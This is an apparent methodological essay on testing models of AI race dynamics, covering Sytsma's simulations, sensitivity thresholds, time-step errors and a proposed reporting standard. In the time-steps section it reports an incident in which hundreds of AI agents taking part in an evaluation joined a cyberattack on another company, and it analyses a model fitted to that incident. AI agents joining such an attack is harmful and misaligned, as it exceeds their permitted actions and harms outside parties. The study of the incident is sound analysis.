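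Sometimes, though, the long-run result is more fragile than the transient one. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario with binding hardware and fast capital, raising learning and reinvestment by 20 percent each moves the leading eigenvalue from −0.022 to +0.004 a year, so parity becomes unstable. But after 18 months, a displacement along the slowest direction would be 97 percent of its original size with the original values and 101 percent with the higher ones. Raising either parameter alone by 20 percent leaves parity stable, so an analyst who varied them one at a time would miss the change.

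Sytsma varied key parameters of each scenario by 20 percent, and the kind of outcome stayed the same in at least 80 of 81 runs. This is good evidence about the shape of the 20-year paths, but it doesn't establish whether parity is stable.

### Starting position

In the earlier example using Gan's equation, a leader that starts 30 points ahead is still 0.8 points ahead at an 18-month milestone, although the follower wins in the long run. A simple test of this result is to change each input until the conclusion reverses.

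| Input | Value used | The follower is ahead at the milestone if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 30 points | Below 25.2 points |
| Diffusion | 10% a month | Above 11.5% a month |
| Milestone | Month 18 | After month 19.5 |

An error of about 15 percent in the starting gap or in diffusion would reverse the result, and so would a six-week delay. The analyst should therefore report that the leader stays ahead if its lead today is more than about 25 points. Readers can then compare that threshold with the measurements they trust.

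If we overestimate today's lead, we also overestimate the lead at the milestone. In this example, a five-point error shrinks to 0.8 points by month 18. In an unstable model the error grows, and if leads grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, as in Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario with slack hardware, it nearly triples in 18 months.

Overestimating a half-life also makes a lead look too durable. This matters most when the half-life is about 70 percent of the time to the milestone, or 12.5 months for a milestone 18 months away. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, between 22 and 51 percent of a displacement could remain at month 18. With a half-life of five years and the same relative uncertainty, the range is 73 to 87 percent.

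The starting gap also depends on what the analyst measures. MeriTalk reports that the US leads China by 2.7 percent in model performance but more than tenfold in number of data centres. At a rate of 0.7 a year, the performance lead would take 4.7 years to become twofold, while the data-centre lead is already well past twofold. Each variable therefore needs its own starting value, because neither figure is a good one for the whole competition.

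In Sytsma's simulations, the leader's head start adds between 0 and 1 log units a year to each of its leads in technology, deployment and hardware, so the follower never begins ahead in any of the three. This probably makes divergence look faster than it would be between rivals with different strengths. Rerunning the model with one bloc ahead in technology and the other ahead in deployment would test this.

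### Horizon

The chance that something happens by a certain date can't fall as the date moves later. Sytsma recorded each simulation at eight dates, from the start to year 20, but gives the outcome shares for year 20. By then, 2,024 of the 4,000 runs, or 51 percent, had reached a 100-fold income gap. The runs with self-improvement took about 10 years on average to reach that gap, and the others tended to take longer. The share was therefore probably closer to 25 percent at year 10, and it would have been lower still at 18 months.

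Reporting any one of these shares would not be wrong, but the reader's impression of the danger would depend heavily on which one was reported. An analyst can avoid this by choosing several dates before running the model and reporting the share at each. The dates should cover the range of milestone forecasts, which differ by years.

The threshold needs the same check. Sytsma found that lowering it from 100-fold to 50-fold raised the share of runs that reached it by only about one percentage point. This is only weak reassurance, because a gap that has reached 50-fold is about to reach 100-fold. If the logarithm of the income ratio grows exponentially at a rate of 0.3 a year, going from 50-fold to 100-fold takes about six months. Going from fivefold to 100-fold takes 3.5 years, so a fivefold threshold would be a more demanding test.

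### Parameter ranges

Sytsma drew the self-feedback of the technology gap, $\lambda_x$, uniformly from −0.30 to +0.50. Positive values cover 0.50 of that 0.80 range, so the gap is self-reinforcing in 62.5 percent of the draws by construction.

The lower end of the range comes from research on how quickly R&D loses its value. Sytsma calculated the upper end as

$$\theta s(m-1)\times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

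and rounded it to 0.5. Here 1.4 is the current yearly growth of AI software efficiency in logarithms, and $m=4$ is how many times faster it would grow with automated research. Half of that progress counts towards technology quality ($s=0.5$), and rivals fail to copy a quarter of the speedup ($\theta=0.25$). The evidence cited for these assumptions supports $s$ but not $\theta$. If $\theta$ were 0.1, the upper end would be 0.21 and only 41 percent of the range would be positive. If it were 0.5, the figures would be 1.05 and 78 percent.

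Another problem is that the formula gives the log units a lead gains each year, but the model multiplies $\lambda_x$ by the size of the lead. The two agree only when the lead is one log unit, or a factor of 2.7. For smaller leads, the model has less self-improvement than the formula implies, and for larger leads it has more.

The ranges for learning and deployment feedback also matter. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either. Their product averages 0.25, while the stabilising product $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ cannot exceed 0.108 when both self-feedbacks are negative, so only about 5 percent of the parameter range is stable with slack hardware and fast capital. Stopping both feedback ranges at 0.5 would raise that share to about 14 percent.

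Sytsma warns that the results are not forecasts. But in the accompanying essay, Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", citing the 40 to 60 percent of simulations that reached the 100-fold gap. Those percentages are shares of parameter combinations. They would be probabilities only for someone who believed that every value in the ranges was equally likely and that the parameters were unrelated.

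Readers can instead use their own probability of self-reinforcement. About 78 percent of the self-reinforcing runs reached 100-fold, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Reweighting the two groups, with everything else about the draws unchanged, gives the following shares, which are new calculations from Sytsma's counts.

| Chance that technology leads reinforce themselves | Share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap by year 20 |
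|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as simulated) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

The main result therefore depends mostly on one input. I trust the two conditional figures, 78 and 5 percent, more than any number in the right-hand column, though they also depend on the other ranges.

Small differences between simulated shares can also be noise. Each combination of head start and capital regime had 500 runs, so a share near 20 percent has a standard error of almost two percentage points. The share of runs that converge ranges from 20.0 to 23.6 percent across the eight combinations, which is about what chance would produce.

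### Fitting a model to a race that happens once

Better data would narrow these ranges, but it's hard to estimate a model's parameters from a system in a long transient. Ecologists simulated a simple population model with a long transient and added noise, then had trouble recovering the parameters with four statistical methods. A single simulated history could still give some evidence of a ghost, and the estimates improved with more histories of the same process. Noise also made the transients shorter on average, so an analyst who leaves it out will tend to overestimate the delay.

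Abbott and Dakos (2020), in *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, warn that people may mistake a frequent or persistent transient state for a stable equilibrium. The half-life formula for open-weight models can lead to this mistake because it assumes that the measured lag is already at its resting value. Suppose the lag is three months now but is falling toward two, and followers' own research runs at half the leader's speed. The formula then gives a half-life of 4.2 months, when the true one is 2.8. Dborin's finding that the average lag had stayed just under five months is some evidence that it was at rest.

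The gain from repeated histories is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a gap fluctuates randomly around its rest point and closes at rate $k$ a year. If researchers observe $n$ independent races for $T$ years each, the standard error of their estimate of $k$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2k}{nT}}$$

With a half-life of five years, $k$ is 0.14. Three years of data on one race give a standard error of about 0.30, so researchers couldn't tell whether the gap tends to close or grow. Reducing the standard error to half of $k$ would take about 58 years of data on one race or six years on ten races. With a half-life of six months, six years of data on one race would be enough. Measuring the gap every week instead of every month hardly helps, because successive measurements mostly repeat the same information.

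Short records also tend to make convergence look faster than it is. Any short series moves back and forth across its own average, which looks like a pull towards a rest point even if there isn't one.

The race to a particular AI milestone will happen only once. Researchers can treat each new generation of models, or each capability, as a partial repeat, but these share the same chips, companies and methods, so they are not independent. If every pair of $n$ measurements has a correlation of $r$, together they estimate an average about as precisely as $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent measurements. Eighteen benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones.

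A sudden large lead, like the one OpenAI had after releasing o1, is more useful than many quiet months of leaderboard scores, because its decline stands out from the noise.

A single race also can't show whether a predicted probability was right. If a model gives a 30 percent chance of catastrophe before the milestone and none happens, that estimate could be accurate or badly wrong. It's better to publish predictions that researchers can check repeatedly before the milestone, such as how long rivals will take to match each new release.

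### Time steps and the order of events

Modellers usually calculate a path in small steps of time, and steps that are too long can create behaviour that isn't in the model. Suppose a lead has a half-life of six months, so 25 percent of it should remain after a year. The simplest method, Euler's method, estimates each change by multiplying the current rate of change by the length of the step. With one-year steps it gives −39 percent, which puts the follower in front. A year later, the original leader is ahead again. An analyst could easily mistake this for rivals trading the lead, as US and Chinese developers have done.

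When a lead is growing, the same method errs in the other direction. A lead that grows continuously at a rate of 0.7 a year should become 16 times as large in four years, but one-year steps make it only eight times as large. Halving the step until the answer stops changing reveals both errors.

Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, found a subtler version of the problem. A mean field game models a large population in which each player responds to the population's overall behavior. Graber tested one against the hourly record of an incident in July 2026, when 684 of about 1,200 AI agents sharing a message board during an OpenAI evaluation joined a cyberattack on another company. The share of present agents taking part stayed at about 22 percent for 32 hours, then rose to 92 percent in about 13 hours, so the record contains a long transient with known dates.

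Graber set six targets in advance, including total participation, the early plateau and the hour of the jump, and gave each a tolerance. The first version of the model got total participation and the hour of the jump about right but never produced the plateau. A three-parameter S-shaped curve with no theory behind it fitted cumulative participation better than the five-parameter model.

In the next version, participating agents could make a discovery that made joining more attractive. Graber solved it from two starting guesses, that nobody took part and that everybody did. The two guesses led to different equilibria for 9 percent of the parameter combinations. With one-hour steps, three equilibria matched both total participation and the high level after the jump. All three vanished with half-hour or quarter-hour steps, because the agents' calculated gain from joining had been no larger than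 the error from the one-hour steps.

The discovery also came too late, typically 11 hours after the jump it was supposed to cause. Only agents already taking part could search for it, so it couldn't explain why they started. Comparing total participation alone would not have exposed this, and a race model can fail in the same way. For example, if an analyst claims that a safety agreement slowed developers down, the agreement has to come before the slowdown on the model's path.

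Graber then took the discovery times from the record and let agents differ in their beliefs. The best version had less than half the S-curve's error. But because the discovery times were inputs, the fit is evidence about how agents responded to discoveries, not about why the discoveries happened when they did. Similarly, a race model that takes its milestone date from a forecast can't be used as evidence for that date.

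Graber also ran the recorded history backwards. The first version of the model fitted the true history better (error 0.054) than the reversed one (0.073), while the S-curve fitted the reversed history better. This test takes little work and helps show whether a good fit depends on the order of events or only on the general shape of the curve.

A good fit doesn't necessarily identify the parameters. In the first version, a 20-fold change in the agents' beliefs, offset by a change in the risk they perceived, moved total participation only from 54 to 56 percent. An analyst who reported the best-fitting values as measurements would claim far more than the data support.

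### A minimum reporting standard

Before accepting a claim about the next few years, a reviewer could ask the analyst for the following:

1. A list of every starting value and rate, with its unit and either a source or the word "assumed".
2. The value of each important input at which the conclusion reverses, next to the plausible range for that input. If the reversal falls inside the range, the analyst must state the conclusion as a condition. The analyst should also change important inputs in pairs.
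3. Results for at least four dates chosen in advance, including an early and a late forecast of the milestone.
4. For simulations with random parameters, the share of draws that favour the main result by construction, and separate results for the draws that don't. The analyst should call a share of runs a probability only if the ranges represent somebody's stated beliefs.
5. The same results with half the time step, a different starting guess for any equilibrium, and a new set of random draws.
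6. The predicted date of each main event, with a check that causes come before their effects.
7. If the analyst has fitted the model to data, a comparison with a simple curve, and at least one correct prediction that played no part in the fitting.
8. Code that reproduces the main figures.

If halving the time step changes the conclusion, or an effect comes before its supposed cause, the reviewer should reject the result until the analyst has fixed the model. Problems with starting values or ranges are usually less serious, because the analyst can often keep the result by stating the conditions under which it holds. A policymaker can then judge whether those conditions are likely.
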